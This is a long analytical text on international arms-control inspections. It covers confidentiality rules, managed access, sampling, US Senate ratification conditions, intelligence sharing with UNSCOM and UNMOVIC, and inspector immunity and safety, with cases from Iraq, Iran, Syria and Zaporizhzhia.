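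Saudi Arabia accepted a condition that all the main suppliers shared. For years it had a Small Quantities Protocol, which exempts countries with very little nuclear material from most routine inspection, and it was slow to respond when the IAEA asked it to change this. In September 2023 it announced that it would give up the exemption, a decision that the Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* treats as a concession in negotiations over relations with Israel. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* page dates the change to the safeguards agreement to 31 December 2024. Saudi Arabia would have needed to make this change before fuelling a reactor, whichever member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group supplied it.

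If the Saudi agreement enters into force, the Emirates may be the next to press for looser American terms. A clause they negotiated in 2009 would then let them ask for consultations about whether they, too, should be free to enrich uranium.

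## Rules on what inspectors may learn, keep and share

A supply agreement can get an inspector into a factory, but the owner will still worry about the secrets she may take away. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this in a separate annex. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the annexes have the same legal force as the articles, so members cannot treat the secrecy rules as optional.

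The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, covers the handling of information from the first declaration to the investigation of a leak. The IAEA began with much less. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, obliges the Agency to take every precaution to protect secrets. The Agency may share details of a country's safeguards only with its Board and with staff who need them. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol, finalised four years after states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, also requires general principles for handling confidential information, terms of employment that protect it and procedures for breaches. These requirements are close to the headings of the Confidentiality Annex.

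### Declaration and classification

Before inspections begin, each member declares its relevant chemical activities to the OPCW. The OPCW must specify as precisely as possible what information it needs, which makes it harder for officials to expand their requests case by case.

Information becomes confidential when the state it concerns marks it as confidential, or when the OPCW's Director-General judges that a leak could damage that state or the working of the Convention. The OPCW sorts confidential information into three levels, from restricted to highly protected. Under guidance from OPCW (2008), the state that supplied the information makes the final choice of level.

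This makes states more willing to declare things, but it gives them no reason to limit what they classify. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Amy Smithson, 1998) reports that in the Convention's first year, some members were extremely reluctant to release anything about weapons programmes they had long denied. One government had declared a chemical stockpile to the OPCW without telling the public. Later accounts identified the country as South Korea, which OPCW documents for years called only "a State Party". Inspectors could still check the stockpile and watch its destruction, so the secrecy limited public knowledge more than it limited verification.

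Under paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, a state can keep especially sensitive plant designs on its own premises instead of sending them to the IAEA, provided IAEA staff can return to examine them.

### Managed access on site

When a team arrives at a chemical plant, its hosts may point out equipment, documents or areas that they consider sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors must work as unobtrusively as their task allows, and they may not record incidental information unrelated to compliance. An inspector who notices that a paint factory has found a cheaper way to dry pigment must leave it out of her notes, although she may remember it. The OPCW and the government can agree in advance which areas of an individual plant inspectors may enter, which records they may read and which papers stay on site.

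Challenge inspections are harder to manage because they can take place at sites for which nobody has negotiated such details. Masahiko Asada sets out the timetable in a chapter of *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006). The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. It can then dispute the site's boundary, but within 108 hours of the team's arrival it must let the team inside the boundary that the accuser requested. The state therefore has about five days to prepare.

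During that time, the inspected state must log, photograph and film vehicles leaving the site until the team takes over. Asada considers this monitoring meaningless if the state intends to hide evidence. The inspectors' samples are a better safeguard. Once the team reaches the boundary, it can test air, soil and waste water in a strip 50 metres wide around the outside.

Inside the site, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hid is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

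Several experts cited by Asada believe that chemical weapons production leaves traces even after extensive cleaning. If they are right, inspectors can tolerate the five-day delay as long as they eventually reach the vessels in which the chemicals reacted. A cover that keeps them from testing those vessels would hinder the inspection more than the delay would.

No member had requested a challenge inspection by the Convention's review conference in 2023, so practical experience of managed access comes mostly from other inspections. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant at Resende, saying it wanted to protect their design from industrial spying. After months of negotiation, the IAEA accepted an arrangement that let inspectors see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves.

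The inspectors could still answer their main question, whether the plant was diverting uranium, because they could measure the uranium that entered and left and test how far the plant had enriched it. Some outside experts suspected that the panels hid technology Brazil had bought abroad, but the technology's origin had little bearing on that question.

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol allows managed access for safety or security reasons, or to protect commercial secrets and information that could help others build weapons, but the arrangements may not prevent the Agency from doing what it must to give credible assurance that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A state can cover a control panel, for example, but it cannot close off the only room where inspectors could check for such material or activities.

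### Samples and readings

Laboratory analysis of a sample can reveal traces of products and processes that no inspector would notice by eye. Both honest companies and cheats therefore worry about sampling, and governments have bargained over who collects the samples and where they go.

In 2015 the IAEA wanted to test a building at Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past explosives work related to nuclear weapons. Under a compromise that September, Iranian technicians took samples from the building's surfaces while the Agency monitored them by camera. Critics objected that a suspect should not collect the evidence. The samples still contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that nuclear material had been used there. Iran had been altering the site since 2012, and the IAEA concluded that this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what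 had happened. The years of delay probably hindered verification more than the sampling procedure did.

Radiation readings from a nuclear weapon component are even more sensitive, since a detailed measurement could reveal the weapon's design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices called information barriers, which take the full measurement inside a closed system and display only whether the object passes an agreed test, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium. The owner has to be sure that the device does not store or transmit the full reading, and the inspector that nobody has rigged it to show a pass. They demonstrated prototypes but never put the system into regular use.

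### Storage and release

The OPCW stores most confidential information at its headquarters in The Hague, but photographs and plans that inspectors need only at one plant can be kept locked up at that plant. The organisation keeps records, as far as it can, in a form that does not directly identify the plant, so someone who stole a file might learn a reactor's layout without learning whose reactor it was.

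Staff see confidential material only if they need it for their work, and a written job description sets the limits of each person's access. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets clearance to see its confidential information. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but their general duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date.

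Other members need some of this information so that they don't have to take each other's compliance on trust. They routinely receive declarations and general reports on verification, which they must protect according to their classification. The OPCW can publish general information if its governing bodies agree, and more specific information if the state concerned consents. An inspection report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and officials can put it into a less sensitive form before sharing it more widely.

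A government's own transparency laws can also expose secrets. For example, a company might use the Freedom of Information Act to ask the U.S. government for a rival's chemical declaration. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* exempts such business information from release but lets the government share it with the OPCW and other members as the Convention requires.

The IAEA finds it harder to keep secrets once it reports to its Board. The 35 governments on the Board need specific information about a country to judge whether it has broken its agreement. But restricted reports on Iran have repeatedly reached journalists on the day the IAEA circulated them, and Iran has long accused the IAEA of failing to protect confidential information.

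### After a leak

The OPCW's Director-General must promptly investigate if there is enough evidence of a breach of confidentiality, or if any member state alleges one. He must discipline staff who have broken the rules, and in serious cases he may waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission appointed by the members considers disputes that involve both a member state and the organisation.

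Under the Annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff. A company that lost a valuable process because of a dishonest inspector could recover damages only if the Director-General waived the inspector's immunity and the inspector had enough money to pay. This weakness was one of the main reasons the United States Senate attached conditions to its approval of the Convention.

### The Senate's conditions of 1997

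On 24 April 1997, five days before the Chemical Weapons Convention was due to take effect, the US Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* (1997). In the White House statement *To the Senate of the United States* (1997), President Clinton promised to implement the 28 conditions in the resolution, S. Res. 75. The conditions bound the president but not the OPCW, which they influenced through American money, intelligence and consent to inspection.

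Condition 3, printed in the Congressional Record (1997), required the OPCW to have an independent oversight office with access to all its records and staff. The office had to check each year that the OPCW was storing confidential information securely, and to protect people who made complaints. If the president did not certify within 240 days of ratification that the office existed, the United States would withhold half its assessed contribution.

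Senators exempted the OPCW's first year from this penalty, and Clinton certified the office on 19 December 1997, before the exemption ran out, so the condition never cost the OPCW any money. In *Certification Concerning the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, Clinton (1998) stated in one sentence that the organisation had expanded its internal audit office into an Office of Internal Oversight, but he did not describe how well the new office protected information.

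Condition 16 covers leaks of American business secrets. The president must notify Congress within 30 days of receiving persuasive information that an OPCW employee deliberately disclosed such a secret without authority and that an American person or company lost money as a result. The Director-General then has 270 days to waive the employee's immunity. If he does not, the United States withholds half of each annual contribution until he does, or until the president certifies that the injured party is satisfied with the outcome.

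The Annex lets the Director-General decide whether a breach is serious enough to justify a waiver, but he would have to decide knowing that a refusal could cost half the American contribution. The injured company would also gain unusual influence, because a settlement that satisfied it could release the money.

The same condition covers a leak that involves both a member state and the OPCW. The president must then certify that the Convention's disputes commission has been set up to consider the breach. Without that certification, the United States again withholds half of each contribution. Because each penalty is added to any others required by law, two unresolved breaches could, on a literal reading, stop the entire American payment.

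No president is publicly known to have used Condition 16. That could mean that the threat deterred leaks, that OPCW staff would have protected the information anyway, or that companies found it too hard to prove where a leak came from.

Congress gave companies a second remedy in the law it passed in October 1998 to carry out the Convention. A company can sue the United States government if inspectors take or reveal its secrets without permission. Once the company has made an initial case, the government must disprove it. This spares the company from pursuing a foreign inspector abroad and gives the government a financial interest in preventing leaks.

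Condition 5 protected American intelligence. Before the United States shared any with the OPCW, the president had to certify that procedures were in place to remove anything that could reveal its source. Officials also had to conclude that a leak would do at most minimal damage to national security. The Director of Central Intelligence could waive these requirements when vital security interests were at stake, but had to certify each case to the responsible committees of Congress. A breach did not lead to the withholding of dues, but the president had to report any unauthorised disclosure to the intelligence committees within 15 days.

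The rule on minimal damage protects sources, but intelligence that would do little harm if leaked may also be of little use to inspectors. A state requesting a challenge inspection has to supply the information behind its suspicion. Asada suggests that fear of exposing sources may be one reason the United States has never requested such an inspection.

Under Condition 18, no sample collected in the United States under the Convention may leave the country for analysis. The White House's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1997) contains Clinton's certification to this effect, dated the day after the Senate vote. The United States could enforce the condition by refusing to release a sample, so no dues were at stake. Congress wrote the ban into law in 1998.

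| Subject of the condition | Share of dues to be withheld | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight office | 50% if not certified, except in the first year | Certified in December 1997 |
| Leak of business secrets by an OPCW employee | 50% of each annual payment until a waiver or settlement | No publicly known use |
| Leak involving a member state and the OPCW | 50% of each annual payment until the commission is set up or the dispute is settled | No publicly known use |
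| Sharing of intelligence | None | Waivers reported to committees of Congress |
| Samples leaving the country | None | Certified in April 1997, made law in 1998 |

Smithson objected strongly to the ban on exporting samples. She argued that inspectors carry their own equipment and would rarely need an outside laboratory, but that when they did, its analysis could settle whether a country had cheated. She predicted that other governments would exploit the American exemptions to block inspections in their own countries.

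The ban is less damaging if inspectors can use qualified laboratories inside the United States. Government laboratories at Edgewood in Maryland and Livermore in California have both held OPCW designation for this work. However, a country accused of making chemical weapons would be unlikely to convince its rivals of its innocence if its own government's laboratories analysed the evidence.

It is harder to show that other countries copied the American terms. India requires an enforcement officer to accompany inspectors, according to guidance from NACWC, its national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. American law similarly requires an FBI agent to accompany each team. But the Convention itself provides for national escorts, so the similarity does not prove that India copied the United States. There is clearer evidence of resentment. At the Convention's 2003 review conference, the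 United States accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons, and Iran replied that American legislation violated the Convention, according to Asada.

### Refusing inspection on grounds of national security

The U.S. Code's *National security exception* (1998) went further than the Senate's conditions. It lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if he decides the inspection could threaten national security. The Convention gives members no such right, and Asada concludes that a president who used the exception to stop a challenge inspection would put the United States in breach.

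The Senate's demand for search warrants is easier to defend because the Convention allows for them. Condition 28 requires the government to obtain a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. The Convention requires a state to give inspectors as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional rules on searches and property. This provision can also protect owners in other member states with similar constitutional rules. Governments may not use it to hide a violation, but a slow or unsuccessful warrant application could still keep inspectors out.

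The American Additional Protocol itself contains a national security exclusion. The United States signed the protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in January 2009. It accepted the standard text, except where inspection would give the IAEA access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to related places and information. It can also use managed access to protect such activities. The IAEA agreed to this wording, so the United States does not violate the protocol when it refuses access under the clause.

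The IAEA loses little direct knowledge about nuclear weapons through the exclusion. The NPT recognises the United States as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so inspections there could not show that it has no such weapons. The US protocol mainly serves to give the IAEA information about civilian work and exports, and to show other countries that American companies accept some of the same burdens as their own companies do.

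If a state without nuclear weapons had the same clause, it could wreck the inspection system. A secret bomb programme is an activity of direct national security significance, so the state could use the clause to keep inspectors away from what they had come to find. The exclusion creates a diplomatic problem even for the United States, because American officials have urged other governments to accept the protocol without such a clause and can easily be accused of demanding more openness than their own country will accept.

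### UNSCOM and the intelligence agencies

The American terms were meant to limit what inspectors could learn and reveal. In Iraq, governments used the inspectors they supported to collect secrets for themselves.

UNSCOM needed national intelligence because Iraq was moving documents and equipment ahead of its teams. The United States flew U-2 spy planes for the commission, and several governments, including Israel's, supplied intelligence or helped interpret it. Governments kept paying most of the inspectors they lent, and these inspectors' careers depended on the ministries and agencies they would return to.

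From 1996, UNSCOM teams used radio scanners to listen for Iraqi officials giving orders to hide evidence. UNSCOM could not decode and translate all the recordings itself, so it relied on foreign agencies. The office that hid weapons work also guarded Saddam Hussein, so a recording useful to an inspector could also help someone planning a coup.

In January 1999, the *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* reported that the United States had used this eavesdropping to gather intelligence for its campaign against Saddam's government. American officials acknowledged that they had worked closely with UNSCOM but said they had done so to help it find weapons. In March, the *Post* reported a separate operation in which American technicians had hidden listening equipment, without UNSCOM's knowledge, in the system that relayed pictures from its remote cameras. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied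 that he had let any government use the commission for spying.

The two reports pointed to different problems. UNSCOM could have restricted what happened to recordings it knew about, but a rule for its own staff would have done much less to stop a government that was secretly using UNSCOM's equipment.

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain began bombing, and Iraq did not let them return. The revelations came later, so they did not drive the inspectors out. Iraq had also obstructed inspections for years before then. But the revelations supported Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were spies, and made it much harder for UNSCOM's supporters on the Security Council to argue that the commission should resume its work.

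A United Nations panel led by the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim reviewed the system in early 1999. It recommended that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, except for discussion needed to clarify it. Hans Blix adopted this principle when he became UNMOVIC's chairman in 2000. UNMOVIC hired its own staff on United Nations contracts instead of borrowing people whom governments still paid, and its staff could not take instructions from any government. A single office handled the intelligence that governments supplied.

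These rules reduced the risk of divided loyalty, but they gave governments less in return for their help. An agency that passes on the location of a suspected laboratory wants to know what the inspectors found, partly to learn whether its source is reliable. If it hears little back, it may withhold its best information. Blix later said that UNMOVIC found anything relevant at only three of the sites it visited because of intelligence tips, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. That probably reflects the absence of such weapons in Iraq more than the rule on sharing.

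Staff contracts could not protect UNMOVIC from spying by outsiders. In 2004 Blix said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home, though he had no proof. The Senate's intelligence condition also left room for the United States to share intelligence privately with its own staff inside the OPCW, because the regular reports to Congress need not count intelligence given only to cleared American government staff serving there. The Annex forbids those staff to pass what they learn back to Washington, but other members cannot see what intelligence they receive or check whether they obey.

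### Protection and exemption

The main argument for strict secrecy terms is that states and companies would refuse inspection without them. According to Smithson, the American chemical industry supported the Convention, and the industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies all accepted its verification measures because they considered the safeguards for their secrets adequate. In the test described earlier, these safeguards lower C, the cost of being inspected.

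Domestic politics also mattered in the Senate debate. Ratification needed two-thirds of the senators voting, so it would have failed if eight supporters had changed sides. According to the Congressional Record, Senator Rod Grams of Minnesota told colleagues he would reconsider his support if they removed important conditions. The main holders of the secrets had already accepted the Convention's protections, so some of the extra terms may have done more to win votes than to prevent leaks.

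Critics answer that only powerful states can write such terms for themselves. Any member can threaten to withhold half its dues, but for a member assessed at 0.001% of the OPCW's 2021 budget, half would have been about €360, too little to make anyone change a policy. The United States could make a threat that mattered, and it was important enough to the Convention that other members had little choice but to tolerate its exemptions.

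The critics are right about the national security exception, and about the sample ban if it prevents independent analysis, because both let the inspected state control evidence that might be used against it. Their objection is weaker against the oversight office and the rules on business secrets. These put financial pressure on the OPCW, but they also enforce duties it already owes to every member, and inspectors can still enter a plant and test it.

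The national security exception may also have weakened the United States' right under the Convention to request challenge inspections of other countries. Asada points out that a country the United States accused could respond by requesting a challenge inspection on American territory. The president would then have to admit the inspectors to a site he considered too sensitive, or break the treaty by refusing. An American government that wanted to avoid that choice would have a reason not to request inspections.

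## Legal immunity and physical safety for inspectors

An inspector abroad is subject to the local police, courts and border guards unless the host country has agreed otherwise. Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) sets the terms for OPCW inspectors. The terms for IAEA inspectors are spread over several agreements. The *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959, INFCIRC/9) covers immunity. Each country's safeguards agreement covers designation, and an Additional Protocol, where there is one, adds rules on designation, visas and communications.

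### Designation and visas

A host country can refuse an inspector before she travels. The OPCW sends every member a list of inspectors with their names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications. A member can exclude an inspector without giving a reason, but it must object in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list, or it is taken to have accepted her.

Iran's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the Agency's standard model. The Director General can designate an inspector only if Iran has accepted that person. Iran is supposed to reply to a proposed designation within 30 days, but its silence does not count as consent.

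Under the Additional Protocol, an inspector is designated unless she is rejected within three months. Euratom holds this right of rejection under the version for European Union countries, the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1998), and other states hold it under the model protocol.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Iran's 1974 agreement | Additional Protocol |
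|---|---|---|---|
| State does not reply to a proposed name | Accepted after 30 days | Not accepted | Accepted after three months |
| State objects to an inspector it had accepted | Takes effect after 30 days | No waiting period; the Agency must confirm the withdrawal immediately | Same rule as in Iran's agreement |
| Visa | Within 30 days, valid for two years | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month of a request, valid for one year |

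The delay before a state's objection to an inspector takes effect matters because the state might otherwise wait to see who was coming and then object. Once the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has announced an inspection, the host state cannot remove anyone named on the team. Iran's safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no such rule. The IAEA normally has to name the inspectors when it notifies Iran of a visit, and Iran can object to any of them at any time.

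If states refuse so many inspectors that too few remain, the OPCW's Director-General can refer the matter to the Executive Council, its 41-member governing body. The IAEA's Director General can likewise refer it to the Board. Neither treaty specifies how many refusals are too many.

A government can also accept an inspector and then delay her visa. If an agreement sets a fixed deadline for issuing the visa, the inspectorate can call any delay past that date a breach. Iran's agreement sets no such deadline.

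### Arrival, equipment and communications

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must name points of entry from which an inspection team can reach any inspection site within 12 hours. When a team arrives, the host must admit it immediately and do everything in the host's power to ensure that the team travels safely to the site and later out of the country.

Border officials may examine an OPCW team's equipment while the inspectors watch. They can exclude any instrument that does not match the OPCW's approved list or lacks the right documents. This procedure limits both the host's risk of admitting a hidden transmitter and the inspectors' risk of having a detector they need confiscated. The IAEA immunities agreement exempts the Agency's property from search, confiscation, customs duties and import restrictions, but has no comparable procedure for settling doubts about a particular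 instrument.

An OPCW inspector may contact headquarters throughout her stay, in code if she wishes, and her team may use their own radios around the site's perimeter. IAEA staff may use codes and sealed bags, and the host may not censor their official messages. The Additional Protocol extends this protection to data that cameras and sensors transmit when no inspector is present. The IAEA may also, in consultation with the host, use satellite systems that the country does not otherwise have.

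### Papers, samples and freedom from arrest

OPCW inspectors have much the same protection as diplomats. The police may not arrest them, enter their hotel rooms or read their notes, and courts may not try them for crimes or hear most civil claims against them. According to the OPCW, the drafters gave full diplomatic protection to inspectors of every rank because some of their work is intrusive and the host state might interfere with it.

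An IAEA inspector is immune from arrest, detention and seizure of her baggage, but only as far as her work requires. She is also immune from prosecution for what she says, writes and does in her official capacity.

Suppose an OPCW inspector and an IAEA inspector each knock down a pedestrian while driving to dinner on a day off. A local court could not try the OPCW inspector unless the Director-General waived her immunity. The IAEA inspector would have no immunity from prosecution for the accident, though she could argue that the police must not detain her if doing so would stop an inspection. Both inspectors keep their immunity for official acts after they go home.

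The papers of both OPCW and IAEA inspectors are inviolable. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex also explicitly protects samples, subject to the Convention's other rules, whereas the IAEA agreement protects them only as Agency property. This difference could matter if airport officials claimed that a swab from a wall belonged to their government.

Legal immunity doesn't help an inspector if the officer in front of her has never heard of it. OPCW inspectors therefore carry a United Nations travel document with the Annex's section on immunities printed inside. Governments can also write the protections into their own law. Britain did this in an order whose *Part V Experts* protects IAEA inspectors from lawsuits, arrest and seizure of baggage.

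The Chemical Weapons Convention gives OPCW inspection teams immunities, so they do not need separate agreements with individual countries. Ordinary OPCW staff often depend on such agreements, and the organisation lists 44 in force. IAEA members have to accept the agency's immunities agreement separately and can attach reservations, but a safeguards agreement such as Iran's requires the country to give inspectors the same protections.

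### When an inspector misbehaves

Inspectors have immunity to protect the inspectorate's work, so the organisation can waive it. The OPCW's Director-General may waive it if immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the Convention. The IAEA must waive it under a similar test, but the difference is small in practice because each organisation decides for itself whether the test is met. The United States Senate tried to influence the OPCW's decision by threatening to withhold dues over leaked business secrets.

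A host that suspects abuse of a privilege must first consult the organisation. With the IAEA, an unresolved dispute can go to the International Court of Justice, whose opinion both sides must accept. If the Court finds abuse, the host may withdraw that privilege, but not in a way that stops the Agency from doing its main work.

The IAEA agreement forbids a host to expel an inspector for anything she does in her official capacity. The host can expel her for misconduct outside her duties, but only if its foreign minister approves after consulting the Director General. However, a safeguards agreement like Iran's weakens this protection by letting the host end her designation without alleging misconduct.

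### Iraq and the right to choose inspectors

After the Gulf War, Iraq had to accept broader terms. Its exchange of letters with the United Nations (1991) gave UNSCOM's leaders diplomatic status and gave its other staff and experts the immunities in existing agreements. Iraq could not refuse anyone, and UNSCOM only had to send it the names of its members and technical experts. Iraq also had to provide escorts whenever UNSCOM thought it needed them.

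The letters took effect when the first inspectors arrived. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* dates this to 14 May 1991, three days before Iraq's foreign minister signed his acceptance. In late June, inspectors tried to intercept trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

A more serious test came in September, when a team led by the American inspector David Kay found papers on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad building. Iraqi officials confiscated the papers and returned only some. The next day, 24 September, the team collected more papers at a second building and refused to give them up. Iraqi guards kept the 44 inspectors in the car park for four days.

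Iraq was violating the team's rights to take records away and to move freely. In the car park, the right to communicate was the most useful, because the inspectors had satellite telephones. They used these to keep in touch with headquarters and give interviews to journalists, which made it harder for Iraq to harm them unnoticed.

The Security Council demanded that Iraq let the team leave with the documents, and the United States threatened force. Iraq gave way on 28 September, after both sides had listed the papers. Nobody withheld new support, since Iraq was already under an almost complete trade embargo. The threat of bombing probably did more than the embargo to end the stand-off, because the embargo would have continued whether or not the inspectors left that week.

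In July 1992 UNSCOM wanted to search Iraq's agriculture ministry. Inspectors waited outside for more than two weeks while hostile crowds gathered, then left after a man tried to stab one of them. Iraq eventually admitted inspectors from countries that had not fought it in the Gulf War, although under the letters it had no right to influence who went in. The inspectors found nothing of importance, but Iraq had had about three weeks to clear the building.

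In October 1997, Iraq announced that it would no longer accept American inspectors. The Security Council barred the Iraqi officials responsible for obstruction from travelling abroad and postponed its next review of sanctions until April 1998. Iraq expelled the Americans anyway. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, withdrew most of the other inspectors because he would not let a host choose inspectors by nationality. Russia mediated, and about a week later Iraq let everyone return.

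Postponing the review was a weak use of conditional support. Iraq did not expect the United States to agree to lift sanctions at the next review, so it lost little when the Council delayed it.

Paragraph 7 of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441* (2002) gave UNMOVIC and the IAEA the power to choose their own inspection teams and required them to pick the most qualified and experienced people available. An earlier American draft would have let each permanent member of the Council place its own representative on a team. The adopted text omitted this provision, which gave Iraq less reason to claim that inspectors answered to the United States.

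The draft in Scoop's *Latest Draft UNSC Resolution On Iraq Inspections* gave all personnel the immunities in the UN and IAEA agreements but didn't specify which immunities. The adopted resolution gave personnel the immunities of "experts on mission", who can't be arrested or have their baggage seized. Ordinary UN officials are immune for their official acts but don't have the same general freedom from arrest.

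Other clauses dealt with problems from the 1990s. Inspectors could enter and leave Iraq without restriction, and take documents out without having their bags searched. UN guards would protect their buildings.

When inspectors returned in November 2002, Iraq did not repeat its 1991 siege of inspectors in a Baghdad car park. Hans Blix complained of demonstrations and harassment the following January, but his teams could generally work. The wording of Security Council Resolution 1441 may have helped, as may the build-up of American forces nearby. Iraq did not expel the inspectors. The United Nations withdrew them for their safety on 18 March 2003, shortly before the invasion.

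### Iran and the inspectors it would not have back

On 28 October 2019, a detector at the entrance to Iran's Natanz enrichment plant went off as an IAEA inspector passed through. Iranian officials said it had found traces of explosive nitrates and that she had slipped away to a washroom before they could test her again. They took her travel documents and briefly kept her from leaving the country. Iran then ended her accreditation, and she went home.

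Iran's safeguards agreement gave the inspector the immunities in INFCIRC/9, including freedom from detention. The IAEA disputed Iran's account and called it unacceptable to stop an inspector from leaving. At a special meeting of the Board in November, the United States called the incident an outrageous provocation, and the European Union expressed deep concern. The Board adopted no resolution on it, and no government is known to have withheld support because of it. The United States had already reimposed its sanctions on Iran the year before.

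The operators of a plant with thousands of fragile centrifuges have good reason to check visitors for explosives. But holding the inspector in the country did not establish what the detector had found. An agreed procedure could have done so, with both sides sealing a swab for an independent laboratory to test and the inspector keeping her passport.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors who specialised in enrichment, and it did not need to accuse any of them to do so. It had removed another inspector shortly before. Rafael Grossi said that Iran had now excluded about a third of the core group of the Agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. According to news reports, eight inspectors were affected, and they were French and German. Iran's foreign ministry linked the decision to criticism by the United States, Britain, France and Germany at the Board.

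Grossi condemned Iran's removal of inspectors, saying its effect on inspection was unprecedented, but he acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse its decision. In November Iran agreed to consider accepting four additional experienced inspectors, but it did not promise to take back those it had removed. Iran was already under heavy American sanctions, and no state announced a new penalty specifically for removing the inspectors.

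Iran had also used this right before. In January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions, it rejected 38 inspectors, but the Agency said enough others remained to do the work. In 2010 Iran excluded two more, accusing them of filing a false report. The Agency said it had full confidence in both.

### When refusal is reasonable

Governments have sound reasons to want some control over who inspects them. Intelligence agencies used the inspection system in Iraq for their own purposes, and a host could not be expected to trust every inspector sent by a foreign ministry. An inspector may have leaked information in the past, or her country may be threatening the host with war. Some states would not accept inspection at all without some right to refuse individual inspectors. The Security Council could impose teams on Iraq because Iraq had lost a war, but a body that depends on consent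 has to give states some say over who inspects them.

Still, experience is hard to replace. An inspector who has visited an enrichment plant for years may notice that a pipe has moved or that an operator's explanation has changed. A newcomer can read the earlier reports, but they contain only what someone thought worth writing down.

This also explains why Iran and the IAEA described the 2023 exclusions so differently. Iranian officials pointed out that more than 100 inspectors were still designated for the country. If eight people made up a third of the core group, that group had only about 24 members. Iran could therefore accept far more inspectors than the Agency routinely needed and still deprive it of much of its enrichment expertise.

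Selective exclusion can also give the remaining inspectors a reason to soften their reports, if they can lose their posting over a critical one. The danger is greatest when the host removes inspectors soon after an unwelcome finding, as Iran did in 2010.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles the timing of objections to inspectors better than Iran's safeguards agreement. A state can reject a proposed inspector before designation with little harm, because the inspectorate can propose someone else. Removing an inspector later does more damage, but the Convention delays removal by 30 days and bars states from removing members of an announced team, which makes removal less useful for avoiding a particular visit.

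But the Convention would not have prevented what Iran did in 2023, because a government could still remove the same experts by giving 30 days' notice. A stronger rule would keep an experienced inspector in place until the host accepted a replacement with similar skills, unless the host had credible evidence of spying or another serious offence. Referral to the governing body should also depend on how much expertise is lost, which the number of inspectors removed does not measure.

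Under such a rule, a state that truly distrusts an inspector would have to admit her for longer, and would probably restrict what she could see. The inspectorate might then prefer to send someone else, even if it had the legal right to insist on her.

### Immunity in a war

Syria's chemical disarmament began during a civil war. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2118* (2013) gave personnel designated by the OPCW the immunities in the Verification Annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The resolution had to grant them because the first inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, before the Convention became binding on Syria on 14 October.

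According to the United Nations summary of the resolution, Syria also had to accept any personnel the OPCW or the United Nations designated, so it could not use its ordinary right under the Convention to refuse inspectors. The resolution made Syria responsible for the security of their work and required all parties in the country to cooperate.

The limits of the inspectors' protection in Syria were clear from the start. Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that the inspectors were scientists and technical experts who would have to work amid continuing fighting, and that cooperation from opposition forces would be important. A month earlier, snipers had fired on a UN team investigating chemical attacks near Damascus.

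On 27 May 2014, an OPCW team set out to investigate reports of chlorine attacks in the rebel-held town of Kafr Zita. The Syrian government had promised to protect the team in areas it controlled, and the United Nations had helped arrange a local ceasefire for the rest of the journey. After the convoy left government territory, a roadside bomb hit the lead vehicle. Gunmen then fired on the convoy and briefly held some of its members. All of them returned safely.

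The condition at stake was safe passage. The Syrian government's promise of protection did not cover the place of the attack, and the ceasefire depended on armed groups that were not party to any treaty. The OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, appealed to all sides to cooperate with the mission. The government and the opposition blamed each other for the attack, so it would have been hard to know whom to penalise. No state is known to have withheld support from either side because of it.

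The investigators had lost the chance to take their own samples on site, so they interviewed doctors and witnesses outside Syria. In September 2014 they concluded with high confidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon in three villages, including Kafr Zita. The removal of Syria's declared chemicals also continued, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

An agreement between two armies can also fail to protect inspectors. In December 2024 a drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle during a staff rotation at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, although the Agency had arranged the rotation with both Ukraine and Russia. Nobody was hurt, and each country accused the other.

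Israel began attacking Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped verification when the attacks began. Its inspectors stayed in Tehran through the fighting and were unharmed, but they could not visit the damaged plants.

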